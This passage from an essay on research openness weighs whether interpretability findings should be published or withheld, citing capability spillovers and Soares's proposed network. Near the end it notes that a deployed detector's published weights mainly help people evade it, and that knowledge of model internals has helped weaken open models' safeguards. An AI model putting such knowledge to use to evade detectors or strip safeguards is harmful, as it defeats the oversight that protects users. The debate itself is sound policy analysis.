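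Another reply is that if only cautious researchers withhold their insights, the people who publish most and advance fastest will be those who worry least. But one promising result can do more harm than a hundred minor ones, so caution by a few people may still be worthwhile.

The evidence from model design supports openness for now. The best-documented spillover from safety research, the short convolution, would probably have reached designers without interpretability, so secrecy would not have delayed it much. One of Soares's readers explains why this could change. Designers have found most improvements by trial and error, but each trial costs more as models grow, which gives them a reason to look to interpretability for ideas instead.

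When a company that builds leading models keeps a finding private, its own designers can still use it, but independent auditors and university researchers can't. The finding could therefore improve capability without improving control. The network Soares proposed avoids this only if its members keep their promise, which would be hard for a company whose safety and design teams share offices, computers and a budget.

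Some parts of a result are also safer to publish than others. Publishing how often a detector fails, and on what kind of input, lets others judge whether to trust it. But if the detector is in current use, publishing its exact weights mainly helps people who want to evade it. Published knowledge of models' internals has already helped people weaken the safeguards of open models. A design rule that greatly improves a model on standard tests is the best candidate for delayed publication. Physicists in 1940 found a measured number easier to keep secret than an idea, so a delay will work better for precise settings than for a principle that other teams are close to finding.
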